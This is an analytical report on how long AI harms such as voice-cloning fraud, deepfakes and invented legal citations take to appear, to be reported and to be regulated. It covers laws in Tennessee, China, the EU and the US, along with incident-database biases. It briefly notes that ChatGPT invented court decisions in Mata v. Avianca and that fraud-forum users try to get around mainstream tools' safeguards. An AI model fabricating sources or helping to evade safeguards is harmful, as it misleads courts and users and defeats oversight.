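Since 1984, Tennessee law had protected names and likenesses but not voices, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). The ELVIS Act, signed on 21 March 2024, added voices, including simulated ones, and took effect on 1 July, according to AGORA's *ELVIS Act (Tennessee)*. It protects private individuals as well as celebrities. Because it covers simulations, it would have solved the problem Midler had with the statute in her case. People whose voices are cloned can also sue those who distribute software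 for making unauthorized copies, as JD Supra's *The King Is Dead, Long Live the King* explains.

*PHOTOS* (Tennessee Governor's Office, 2024) called the state's law the first of its kind, which is true only in a narrow sense, because New York had protected dead performers from computer-made replicas, including replicas of their voices, since 2021. The announcement also put the music industry's contribution to Tennessee at more than 61,617 jobs. Those jobs may explain the law's timing better than fraud does, since thieves had allegedly been using cloned voices for five years by then.

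### Labels in China and Europe

China regulated synthetic voices before any of these American measures. Since 1 January 2020, ten months after the call to the British energy firm, Chinese rules on online audio and video have required users and platforms to label false recordings made with deep learning. Unlike Virginia's amendment, the Chinese rules mention deep learning, but a Texas law on election videos had mentioned deepfakes four months earlier.

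The broader deep synthesis provisions, which cover generated text, voices, faces and video, took effect on 10 January 2023. Providers must check users' identities and add a traceable mark to what their systems produce, plus a visible label where the public might be misled. They must also tell users to get consent before editing someone's face or voice. The agencies adopted the rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so China had adopted a rule for machine-written text before an easy tool for fraudulent writing was widely available.

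The EU's labeling duties took much longer, with 64 months between the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 and the date they began to apply, 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), deepfakes must now carry a label, AI-generated content must carry marks that software can read, and chatbots must tell users they are not human. Generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) warns companies not to confuse these duties with the rules for high-risk AI systems, most of which the EU has postponed to December 2027.

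Labels on AI-generated content work best when the people using it aren't trying to deceive anyone. A scammer who uses a fake face on a video call won't disclose it, and someone running an open-weight model at home can often remove the code that adds the mark. Mandatory marking may still help investigators, since many offenders use ordinary commercial services.

### No general offense of automated fraud

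No known law makes it a separate crime to automate a fraud. The closest early rule is California's bot law, in force since 1 July 2019. It forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. Its drafters had social media accounts in mind. Someone who commits fraud with a chatbot already faces far heavier penalties for the fraud itself.

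A few newer laws cover particular methods. Pennsylvania made it a felony in 2025 to use a deepfake to defraud someone. In February 2024, an FCC commissioner mentioned a federal bill that would double the penalty for calls that use AI to impersonate someone with intent to defraud. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has a rule against impersonating businesses and government bodies, whatever the method. In September 2026, the FTC asked whether to update that rule because of how online platforms optimize advertising, according to Newsroom America.

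The lack of a special offense has probably done victims little harm. Prosecutors in the cases above had trouble finding the thieves, and a new statute would not have helped find them.

### Does law always trail harm?

People often say that the law always lags behind technology. The table compares the date of each rule with the earliest relevant harm found.

| Rule | In force | Earliest relevant harm found | Months from harm to rule |
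| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virginia, sexual images | July 2019 | Reddit videos, November 2017 | 20 |
| Texas, election videos | September 2019 | Audio clip of a Chicago candidate, February 2023 | −41 |
| China, labels on synthetic audio and video | January 2020 | Reddit videos, November 2017 | 26 |
| FCC ruling on AI voices | February 2024 | Energy-firm call, March 2019 | 59 |
| Tennessee, voices | July 2024 | Standing's voice on TikTok, by November 2020 | at least 44 |
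| US federal crime, sexual deepfakes | May 2025 | Reddit videos, November 2017 | 90 |
| EU ban on undressing tools | December 2026 | DeepNude, June 2019 | 90 |

Most rules came after the harm, but some came before the first arrests or criminal charges. Virginia's amendment took effect 15 months before the first deepfake arrests found, which were in Japan. The FCC's ruling came shortly before the first criminal charges over a cloned voice, though almost three years after Standing's civil suit.

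The lag in the FCC row also depends heavily on which harm it is counted from. The energy-firm call was a fraud on one company, whereas the 1991 Act is mainly about automated calls to the public. The lag is under a month if it is counted from the New Hampshire calls.

Texas has made it a crime since 1 September 2019 to create a deepfake video with intent to injure a candidate or influence an election and publish it within 30 days of the vote. California followed on 1 January 2020 with a law that banned deceptive audio or video of candidates in the 60 days before an election, unless it carried a disclosure, and gave candidates the right to sue.

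No documented case of a deepfake deceiving American voters preceded either law. A Belgian party had posted a fake video of Donald Trump in May 2018, but it was about climate policy, and the fake Trump said at the end that the video wasn't real. The clip that alarmed American politicians in May 2019, in which Nancy Pelosi appeared to slur her words, was real footage that someone had slowed down. California's law is worded broadly enough to cover that kind of edit. Whether it followed a harm by seven months or preceded one by three years therefore depends on whether AI had to be involved.

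The earliest American case found is an apparently AI-made audio clip of Paul Vallas, a candidate for mayor of Chicago, from February 2023. The New Hampshire calls came eleven months later. Both were audio, and the Texas law covers only video. California's law covered audio. It was originally due to expire at the start of 2023, a few weeks before the Vallas clip appeared, but legislators had extended it.

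### Collingridge's dilemma

Texas acted early but prepared for the wrong medium. David Collingridge described the underlying problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Regulators could easily change a technology's course while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits have formed around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

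Before Stability AI published Stable Diffusion's weights in August 2022, a regulator who wanted to restrict the model would have had to deal with only one company. The EU's ban came 51 months later. It can force companies to add safeguards or withdraw their apps, but it can't remove the copies of the model that people already have.

The argument for acting early is that some decisions, like publishing a model's weights, can't be reversed. The argument against it is that early rules tend to address whatever people happen to be worried about. Collingridge recalled that a British Royal Commission in the early days of the motor car thought its most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. Texas made a similar mistake with deepfakes. It was already known in 2019 that nearly all deepfakes online were pornographic, but Texas legislators worried about their own elections first. They passed a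 law on election videos and did not make sexual deepfakes a crime until September 2023.

This weakens the dilemma a little for deepfakes. By the end of 2017 the main harm was obvious, and the technology was still used mostly by hobbyists. Ignorance of the harm can't explain why Congress didn't create a federal crime until 2025.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. An expiry date like California's makes a law easier to correct, since legislators have to look at it again. General offenses such as fraud go further, because they don't require anyone to predict the method. They can leave gaps like the one in Virginia's law, which legislators fixed with a single sentence once someone had noticed the problem.

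### From passage to enforcement

Victims may also wait months after a law takes effect before anyone is convicted under it. The federal ban on publishing sexual deepfakes took effect on enactment in May 2025. The first conviction came almost 11 months later, when James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty (Office of Rep. María Elvira Salazar, *Rep. Salazar Marks First DOJ Conviction Under Landmark TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 8 April 2026). The Justice Department said he also admitted cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. Prosecutors could therefore have convicted him without the new law. Experts told Michigan Public that such prosecutions are getting harder (*Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI*, 2026).

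Platforms had an extra year, until 19 May 2026, to comply with the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Since then, they have had to let people request removal of an intimate image, real or fake, take it down within 48 hours of a valid request, and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies, according to the FTC (2026). FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026) puts the possible penalty at $53,088 per violation.

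Platforms have an incentive to remove images, because one that wrongly leaves an image up risks that penalty, while one that removes a lawful image in good faith can't be held liable. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that these images do serious harm but calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship". The risk of censorship is real, because platforms have only 48 hours to check whether a request is honest. It is still unclear whether they have removed much lawful material.

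The FTC sent reminders to Amazon, Meta, X and other companies before the deadline and issued warnings the day after, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). Four months later, the FTC was still asking victims to report platforms that had ignored them, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). No FTC case against a platform under the Act has been found. This is weak evidence of inaction, since the agency usually investigates in private and platforms' duty to remove reported images is only six months old.

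More agencies enforce the rules in Europe. The Commission's AI Office supervises AI systems built into the largest online platforms, which should include Grok on X. National authorities handle most of the rest, and the Commission concedes that enforcement will depend on whether member states properly appoint and fund them. A small undressing app may therefore face a well-staffed regulator in one country and one with hardly any staff in another, although the ban took effect in both on the same day.

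## How incident records distort the dates

Regulators and forecasters learn of many AI harms from the news and from databases built on it. Before a case reaches the news, someone has to notice the harm, recognize AI's part in it, keep a record and tell a person who will publish it. A database editor or program then has to find the report and decide that it fits the definition of an incident. Mengesha and colleagues describe these steps as a series of filters. Each step takes time, and any of them can stop a case from being recorded. If the earliest case is stopped, a later one looks like the first.

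### Between the harm and the entry

Some victims, like the voice actor Bev Standing, find out only after the harm has begun, while others know soon but keep quiet. The $35 million theft from a company in January 2020 stayed out of the news for 21 months, so a search for voice-cloning thefts during that time would have missed the largest one.

Databases add a further delay. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) note in *Scheming in the wild* that a report can take days, weeks or months to be entered. The AI Incident Database depends on a small group of volunteers. By Mengesha and colleagues' count, 123 named contributors sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, and most contributors submit articles they happen to read. Late entry doesn't necessarily make the harm date wrong, because editors try to record the day of the event. But people who search the database before the entry is added won't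 find the case, and afterwards the entry makes it look as if people could have known about the harm earlier than they did. Atherton and McGregor allow editors to fall back on the date of the first report. When editors do this, the recorded reporting delay is zero, however long the victim waited to speak up.

Mistakes about whether AI was involved can make the recorded date of a first harm too early or too late. If a human mimic made the 2019 call to the energy firm, the usual date for the first voice-cloning theft is too early. Any date for deepfakes in American courts that relies on the Pennsylvania cheerleader case is also too early if the video in that case was real. When AI causes a harm and nobody notices its role, the recorded date can be too late. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, reviewed more than 750 incidents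 and concluded that some uncertainty of this kind is unavoidable.

Researchers can add to the distortion when they code incidents. When it was unclear from a report whether anyone had been harmed, Li and colleagues assumed the worst case. That is reasonable for a study of what kinds of harm AI can do, but an incident coded this way can't show when harm occurred.

Many harms never become news. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect journalists to prefer incidents that are novel or emotive, that have a human story, or that involve large, measurable harm such as a death. This probably distorts counts more than first dates, because journalists are more likely to cover the first theft with a cloned voice than the four-hundredth. But even the first theft goes unreported if the victim tells no one.

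### One case, several entries

The OECD's monitor can also record one case as several events. Its software adds articles to an event for four days after the event first appears. The OECD says later articles are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". A second step compares each new event with the ten most similar ones on file and uses a language model to merge duplicates, but many remain.

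Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The number of matches rose nearly tenfold, but the remaining cases are too few to estimate growth from.

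Splitting also distorts dates, because an article about a trial may appear as a new incident two or three years after the crime. Someone who finds only that entry will date the harm too late. The OECD also replaced its classification method in November 2024 and has been reviewing older entries, so counts from before and after that month may not be comparable.

An OECD presentation, *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), reports that the number of incidents is rising while their share of all AI-related news events stays about the same. Much of the increase could therefore come from growth in AI news. Another OECD paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, treats the entries as a measure of press coverage, in which some themes gain attention at the expense of others.

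### Nowcasting

Recent months look quieter than they were because some of their incidents haven't been reported yet. Epidemiologists have the same problem with new infections and correct for it by nowcasting, which uses the number of events reported so far to estimate how many have happened. This requires knowing how quickly reports usually arrive.

Suppose that 20 percent of incidents are reported by the end of the month in which they happen, 60 percent by the end of the next month, and all of them by the end of the month after that. At the end of September, the record might look like this (all the figures are invented):

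| Month of the harm | Reported so far | Usual share reported by now | Estimated total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July | 12 | 100% | 12 |
| August | 9 | 60% | 15 |
| September | 3 | 20% | 15 |

Dividing each reported figure by the share of incidents usually reported by that point suggests that harm rose and then leveled off, even though the reported figures fell by three-quarters in two months. The September estimate is uncertain because one more report would raise it from 15 to 20.

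Nowcasting is not much help in finding a first harm, because dividing zero reports by the share of incidents expected to have been reported still gives zero. If three incidents happened in September and each independently had a 20 percent chance of being reported by now, there would be a 51 percent chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) that none had been reported. An empty month at the end of a record is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened.

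The usual shares also come only from incidents that somebody eventually reported. A fraud that nobody ever reports doesn't lower the share reported in the first month, so the correction doesn't account for it.

### Self-driving cars in California

Researchers can rarely check an incident database against a more complete record. Self-driving cars are an exception, because California requires every company testing them on public roads to report collisions within ten days and penalizes those that don't. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen et al., 2026) compared these reports with 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated between July 2014 and February 2025.

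The two records overlap from January 2019. The database never has more than four incidents in a month, while the official record has up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly figures was 0.123, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none, so one series accounts for only about 1.5 percent of the variation in the other. Shifting the database by two months to allow for late reporting raised the correlation to 0.199, which could still be chance. Late reporting therefore doesn't explain most of the mismatch.

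Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "no evidenced occurrence", and applied the same rules to both records. The phases matched in 15.3 percent of months. Some matches would occur even if the labels had nothing to do with each other, and here chance alone would produce 9.7 percent. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, as a fraction of the most it could:

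κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The paper counts 85 overlapping months, although the dates it gives span only 74. By its count, 13 months matched, compared with about eight expected by chance.

The test put the database at a disadvantage. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, while California had at least one collision in every month, so the phases could have matched in at most 39. The two records also cover different things. The database incidents are not all from California, and a language model selected them by topic. Two of the three incidents with the highest severity rating were not crashes of self-driving cars. One concerned the navigation app Waze and a wildfire, and the other concerned claims that Tesla had misrepresented its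 software.

The low kappa mostly shows that news-based counts can't stand in for collision counts. It is weaker evidence about whether the date on any single entry is right. The suspension of Cruise is a better example of a distorted date. Cruise, a driverless taxi company, stopped operating in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the official record fell from between six and eight a month to nearly zero. In the database, self-driving incidents rose slightly over the following six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to press attention. Anyone relying on the database could have concluded that a problem started in the month when it largely ended.

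The average reporting delay for the car incidents was 170 days, but a few very late reports can greatly raise an average. The curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted to the delays implies a median of about 17 days, so half of the reports probably appeared within two and a half weeks.

Their remedy is to have experts interpret the database. They tried this themselves and identified three turning points from its reports: Waymo's first recorded collision in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. These choices are sensible, but the people who made them already knew the industry's history and had analyzed the official data. A fairer test would have experts interpret reports on a technology whose history they didn't know and whose official data they hadn't seen.

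### A turning point for deepfakes

Deepfakes have no official record that would allow a similar comparison. Abraham and colleagues analyzed 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 and tried to work out when the harm became persistent. Raw counts stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. But a count can rise because people use a technology more, because journalists pay it more attention, or because each use has become more dangerous. Separating these causes requires a measure of exposure, or how much people use the technology. Miles driven can serve as that measure for cars, but nobody knows how many deepfakes people make.

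As a substitute, Abraham and colleagues used stars on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A star is a public bookmark that a user gives to a project. They took eight popular projects, six for swapping faces and two for cloning voices, and made each star lose half its weight every 24 months, so that old tools gradually dropped out:

exposure = sum of (stars × ½^(age in months / 24))

With 10,000 stars given today and 10,000 given two years ago, exposure would be 15,000. The team then used exposure, Google searches for "deepfake" and a smooth trend over time to estimate how many incidents to expect each month. The actual number rose above this estimate in March 2022 and, on average, stayed above it for the remaining 43 months. By this analysis, the lasting change came about a year before it showed in the raw counts.

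Stars are a weak measure of use because they reflect programmers' interest, and someone who makes a fake nude through a website or a Telegram bot doesn't give any. The list also dates from December 2025, so it favors projects that lasted. It omits FakeApp and DeepNude, which both mattered a great deal in their time.

The paper attributes the March 2022 shift to the release of two easy face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion. But both seem to have come out in 2023, too late to have caused it. The paper's own list of projects describes Roop as the tool that "triggered the 2023 viral explosion", and Roop may well have contributed to the surge in raw counts.

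It is also possible that nothing special happened in March 2022. Other versions of the same analysis give different months:

| Version of the analysis | Start of the lasting rise |
| --- | --- |
| Main result, with three periods | March 2022 |
| Rerun, stars halving every 24 months | September 2021 |
| Rerun, stars halving every 6 or 12 months | February 2022 |
| Five periods instead of three | January 2023 |

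The first two rows appear to use the same settings, yet their dates are six months apart. With five periods, most of 2022 looks no worse than 2017 to 2020, and the jump comes in January 2023, when the raw counts also rose. Abraham and colleagues prefer three periods because half of the settings they tried produced three, while a fifth produced five. That is a fair but not a strong reason.

The underlying problem is that the database has few early cases. Before March 2022 it had 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month, or about 14 in five years, so a few more reports could move the turning point by months. Having so few cases also undermines the paper's claim that a TikTok policy of August 2020 reduced the risk. The paper compares the three months before the policy with the three months after, and at those rates each period would average less than one incident.

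From March 2022 onward, the database averaged 6.5 deepfake incidents a month, more than 20 times the earlier rate. This seems to be strong evidence of a lasting rise, at least in press reports, that began between late 2021 and early 2023. Deepfakes became a persistent problem 52 months after the first Reddit videos in November 2017 if the rise began in March 2022, or 62 months after if it began in January 2023.

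### Can the delay really be one day?

For deepfake incidents after 2021, Abraham and colleagues found a median reporting delay of one day and a mean of 17 days. Incidents from before 2019 often took several years to be reported. The short delay is believable for a fake video of a politician, because the harm is public and a journalist can report it the next day.

Frauds on companies, by contrast, can take months to become public. The energy firm's loss took five to six months, and the January 2020 theft took 21 months. An impostor allegedly joined a video call for managers at Telekom Malaysia's American subsidiary by May 2025, and prosecutors announced the case a year later. The usual delay may be longer still, because these three cases include only frauds that eventually became public.

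Incidents that come to light late or never may have no effect on the median reporting delay. For example, 100 harmful deepfakes might include 60 public videos reported the next day and 40 frauds. If ten of the frauds come to light after 18 months and the other 30 never do, the database will contain 70 incidents with a median delay of one day. The median would be the same if all 40 frauds had stayed secret.

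If the mean delay is 17 days, no more than about 3 percent of delays can be as long as 21 months, because a larger share would by itself push the mean above 17 days. It seems much more likely that the database is missing most cases with long delays than that such delays have become rare. The data also end in September 2025, so a fraud from January of that year could not show a delay of more than about nine months. Entries that use the date of the first report because nobody knew the date of the harm pull both the median and the mean toward zero.

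Mengesha and colleagues found 21 entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database about investment scams that used deepfakes. In the same year, the FBI received about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud that mentioned AI. The gap gives some idea of how much is missing from the database, but the two figures measure different things, since one entry can cover many victims and a complaint can mention AI even if the scammer didn't use it. The entries don't provide a reliable count of victims either. A language model's estimates of how many people the 21 entries covered ranged from 23 to 970,166.

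Most victims don't complain to the authorities either. Surveys from 2005 to 2017, which Mengesha and colleagues cite, suggest that only about 4.8 percent of people who lose money to mass-market fraud report it to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private American complaints service. If that rate still held and all 4,400 complaints involved AI, there would have been about 92,000 victims. Both assumptions are doubtful, so the figure shows only the possible scale.

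Forecasters can reasonably assume a delay of one day for fakes that people post openly. For frauds, six months to two years fits the known cases better, and a year without reports after a new tool comes out is weak evidence that nobody has used it to steal.

### Dates in court records

Court papers usually give more reliable dates than news reports, but they also have gaps, such as those left by sealed indictments. If prosecutors had already charged someone by the first arrest in the $129 million impersonation case, they filed the charges at least 141 days before the public announcement. Researchers can correct the date once the papers are public, because the papers show when they were filed. Cases that are still sealed can't be counted at all, so the most recent year or two will always appear to have fewer cases than they really had, as in an incident database.

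Early settlements keep disputes out of court records altogether, rather than delaying their appearance. If TikTok had settled with Standing before she sued, there would have been no filing date to record. A company that wants to protect its reputation has good reason to pay early, so the first lawsuit on record may be only the first dispute that the parties failed to settle. School cases can also be hard to find because many courts keep proceedings against minors confidential.

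Charges often don't mention AI either. In the Telekom Malaysia case, the alleged face swap appears only in the description of what the managers did. If prosecutors had left out that detail, a search of court records for AI cases would have missed it. Searching by statute is even worse. The first conviction under the TAKE IT DOWN Act came more than five years after the first Japanese defamation conviction involving AI.

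Incident databases don't fill these gaps. The AI Incident Database files court cases under the original harm, so they are hard to list. The OECD has described adding court rulings to its monitor as a future step. For now, researchers looking for the first charge over a new kind of harm have to search cases of old offenses such as fraud and defamation, country by country, and AI may be mentioned only in passing.

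## Why some lags are short and others long

The table lists the lags for each technology in months. A range means the starting date or the first case is open to dispute.

| Interval | Voice cloning | Face swapping | Text-to-image models | Automated fraud |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstration to first harm | 9 to 28 | 12 to 41 | 4 to 26 | 17 to 102 |
| Easy tool to first harm | 0 to 23 | −2 | 0 | 2 to 27 (written messages) |
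| First harm to first report | 5 to 6 | 1 | under 1 | unknown |
| First harm to first arrest, charge or lawsuit | 26 to 62 | 35 | 11 | unknown |

The bottom row for voice cloning runs from Standing's civil suit against TikTok to the indictment over the fake Biden calls. The top row's range for automated fraud starts at 77 months if only written messages count.

Harm took between 4 and 102 months to follow a demonstration (first row), but never more than 27 months to follow an easy tool (second row). Access therefore seems to explain much of the difference between technologies. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of access, because researchers pick the tool date with hindsight. OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019, and its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) found no significant misuse up to then. Counting GPT-2 as the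 first easy tool for writing would add about three years to the lag for written fraud.

### Access, gain and the remaining steps

*Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019) uses the term "access ratchets" for the progression from a theoretical capability to large-scale use. How far a capability has progressed depends on how much attention it gets, how many resources it takes to adapt it for harm, and whether anyone already uses it that way. For example, Face2Face, a technique for controlling the face in a video in real time, never became a product. According to the paper, this made harmful use much less likely. Face swapping, by contrast, soon became available in an easy-to-use program called FakeApp.

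Easy access doesn't help an offender much if the tool is no better than what he already has. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, it was still difficult in 2019 to get a language model to produce convincing template messages consistently without close human supervision. A fraudster could write one good email himself and send it to thousands of people. The Reddit users, by contrast, got videos of a particular actress that they couldn't otherwise have had at a reasonable price. Even a poor face swap was a large improvement on a photo collage.

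Discussions among criminals fit this explanation. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) finds little successful adoption of AI products made for crime. Members of cybercrime forums mostly try to use mainstream tools or get around their safeguards. The paper argues that economic and social conditions determine what criminals adopt, and warns that a striking case may be an experiment that never leads to harm on any significant scale. A table of first harms therefore doesn't show whether or when persistent harm followed. For deepfakes, it followed more than four years after the first harm.

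The lag also depends on how many steps remain after the AI produces its output. A fake pornographic video causes harm as soon as someone posts it. A thief with a cloned voice still needs a plausible story, a victim with authority to pay, and bank accounts to move the money through.

In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) looked at how far AI had reached into each stage of fraud. They analyzed 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine communities on Dread, a dark-web forum, and assigned each community to a stage. AI spread quickly through the communities where members share tools and techniques. It barely reached the communities about exploiting banks and laundering money, where the first mentions of AI came 18 and 27 months after ChatGPT's release.

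Part of that delay may only reflect how little people post there. From 2018 to early 2026, the general fraud community averaged about 1,750 posts and comments a month, the laundering community 117 and the banking community 67. If one message in a thousand mentioned AI in every community (an invented rate), the general community would have nearly two mentions a month. The banking community would have a 30 percent chance of going 18 months without one, and the laundering community a 4 percent chance of going 27 months without one. The late start in laundering is therefore better evidence of a real difference than the one in banking, and it fits the lack of evidence elsewhere that scammers use AI to move money.

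### Who is in a position to notice

Access, gain and the number of steps affect when harm happens. Whether the victim can tell and whether anyone else has to check mostly affect when people find out. These last two factors can still change the measured lag to the first harm, because researchers can only date a harm that somebody noticed.

AI-written fraud may have followed ChatGPT, or even earlier models, much sooner than the table shows, because victims usually can't tell that a machine wrote the emails. The other fakes were easier to discover. Friends, fans and reporters could recognize an actress in a fake video, and the energy firm's director discovered the fraud when he phoned his real boss.

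Companies that supply or use an AI system can often see what it did better than victims can, but they rarely publicize it. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared 1,901 incidents with the securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2 percent of them. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public.

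### Invented cases in a New York court

In court filings, by contrast, the opposing side has a strong reason to look for mistakes. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued the airline over an injury claim, and Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that he had sued too late. One of the passenger's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a reply, and it invented court decisions that supported his client.

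| Event | Date | Days from the false filing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | −91 |
| Mata's lawyers cite the invented cases | 1 March 2023 | 0 |
| Avianca's lawyers say they can't find them | 15 March | 14 |
| The judge orders Mata's lawyers to produce them | 11 and 12 April | 41 and 42 |
| The lawyers begin to admit what happened | 25 May | 85 |
| Sanctions hearing | 8 June | 99 |
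| The judge sanctions the lawyers | 22 June | 113 |

The harm occurred three months after the tool appeared and was discovered two weeks later. The judge ruled less than four months after the filing. By comparison, more than five years passed between the first alleged theft with a cloned voice and the first criminal charge found over one.

The mistake was easy to find because a legal citation gives the volume and page where a decision should be, so anyone can check whether it is there. Avianca's lawyers listed seven decisions they could not locate, and the judge, P. Kevin Castel, could not find them either. Mata's lawyers then supplied supposed copies. One began as a widow's claim over a death and turned into a man's complaint about an overbooked flight, and in *Mata v. Avianca* Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". The clerk of the court that had supposedly issued the decision confirmed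 that it was not genuine.

The lawyers' professional duty to check their filings did not prevent the false citations. Castel noted that existing rules give lawyers a "gatekeeping role" over the accuracy of what they file. But Peter LoDuca, who signed the document under penalty of perjury, had reviewed only its style. Schwartz admitted he had looked for the full text of one decision and couldn't find it. He assumed it was unpublished or hard to get, because it hadn't occurred to him that ChatGPT could make up a case. People who stood to lose if the citations went unchallenged checked them and exposed the error. The lawyers' names were also on the papers, so nobody had to trace who was responsible.

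Schwartz's case is a less useful guide to how quickly criminals adopt a tool, because he did not set out to deceive the court when he used ChatGPT. An accident requires only that someone trust AI for ordinary work, while a thief must first decide that it is worth the trouble. The harm probably came within three months of ChatGPT's release more because the tool was easy to use than because of anything about courts.

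The *Mata* ruling comes fifth by date in *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's database of decisions in which courts found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. The earliest entry is a Brazilian decision of 14 April 2023, but the lawyer in that case had submitted a fable co-written with ChatGPT rather than an invented precedent. On 8 May, an Australian appeal court rejected fictitious authorities from a man representing himself, but it only suspected that he had used AI. The database lists cases by decision date, so it can't show who filed first.

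*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. The quarterly count for 2026 fell from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter, which would end with about 200 at that pace. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools and doesn't consider the total especially large. The fall from the first quarter to the third seems plausible, but the fourth-quarter figure will probably rise as Charlotin finds more decisions. Courts also rule weeks or months after a filing, so even a complete count would show improvements in the tools late.

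Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, classifies 64 percent of 100 confirmed, suspected or disputed British cases as involving such people and 18 percent as involving lawyers and their firms. We can't tell from these shares which group makes the mistake more often, since nobody knows how many people in each group use AI. Still, the cases show that courts can catch invented citations even when no lawyer had a professional duty to check them beforehand.

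### The same mistake in scientific papers

Researchers also copy invented references from chatbots into their work, but a scientific paper has no opponent who gains by checking them. The comparison with court filings is useful because the mistake and the tools are much the same, and most people in both groups probably don't mean to deceive anyone.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Even before ChatGPT, some references matched no known title because of typing errors or gaps in the catalogs. The team used the share of such references in that period as a baseline and attributed the later excess to AI. The excess appeared in 2023 and grew fastest from mid-2024. They estimate it at 146,932 references in 2025 alone.

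Most of the invented references got past existing checks. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 percent passed moderation at arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before journals review them. Its moderators don't systematically check references. The team also followed 2,241 biology preprints into journals and found that 85.3 percent of the invented references remained after peer review and editing.

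A separate audit published in *The Lancet* in May 2026 found far fewer: 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in early 2026. For late 2025, the audit's rate per reference works out to about a twentieth of Zhao and colleagues' estimate for a similar collection. This is probably partly because the audit started from references with an identifier that could be looked up, while Zhao and colleagues counted any unexplained excess. The scale of the problem is therefore uncertain, but both studies found a steep rise.

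Maxim Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit, told ThePrint that 98.4 percent of the papers his team had flagged remained uncorrected, and that most people assume someone is checking.

In *Mata*, opposing counsel questioned the citations after 14 days. The *Lancet* audit appeared more than three years after the start of the period it covered, although smaller studies had already found tens to hundreds of suspected cases. The 100 to 200 days that journals take to publish a paper explain only part of this difference. In both fields, the first errors seem to have appeared in the year after ChatGPT's release. Checking therefore had little effect on how soon the harm began, but it greatly affected how soon anyone noticed and acted on a particular error.

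### Are the lags getting shorter?

Lags appear to be shrinking. Voice cloning, face swapping and automated phishing were all demonstrated in 2016, and each took at least 12 months from that demonstration to produce a documented harm. Text-to-image models, demonstrated in April 2022, took four months.

Recent technologies have not existed long enough for long lags to be observed. By December 2026, 56 months had passed since OpenAI announced DALL·E 2. If another capability demonstrated that same month takes 77 months to produce a harm, as automated phishing did on the earliest estimate, the harm will not appear until September 2028. Comparing only completed lags will therefore make lags look shorter for newer technologies, even if they are not.

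Companies' responses to security flaws can also make it look as if lags are getting shorter. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examines the policies under which AI vendors accept reports of weaknesses. Researchers published the first model extraction attack, which copies a model by sending it many queries, in 2016, but no vendor stated that its policy covered such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The delay was much shorter for prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into text that a model reads. Vendors may have become faster, or the attention that followed ChatGPT's release may have led them to update their policies for old and new problems together. In that case, prompt injection would have the shorter delay simply because it is the newer problem.

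The time between a capability's demonstration and its release as a usable tool will probably shrink. In 2016 somebody still had to turn a research program into an app, but companies can now add a new ability to a product that millions of people already use, so the demonstration and the release can happen on the same day. Faster release doesn't help police find a suspect, and the delay before the first Japanese arrests was about the same for face swaps as for AI-generated images of celebrities.

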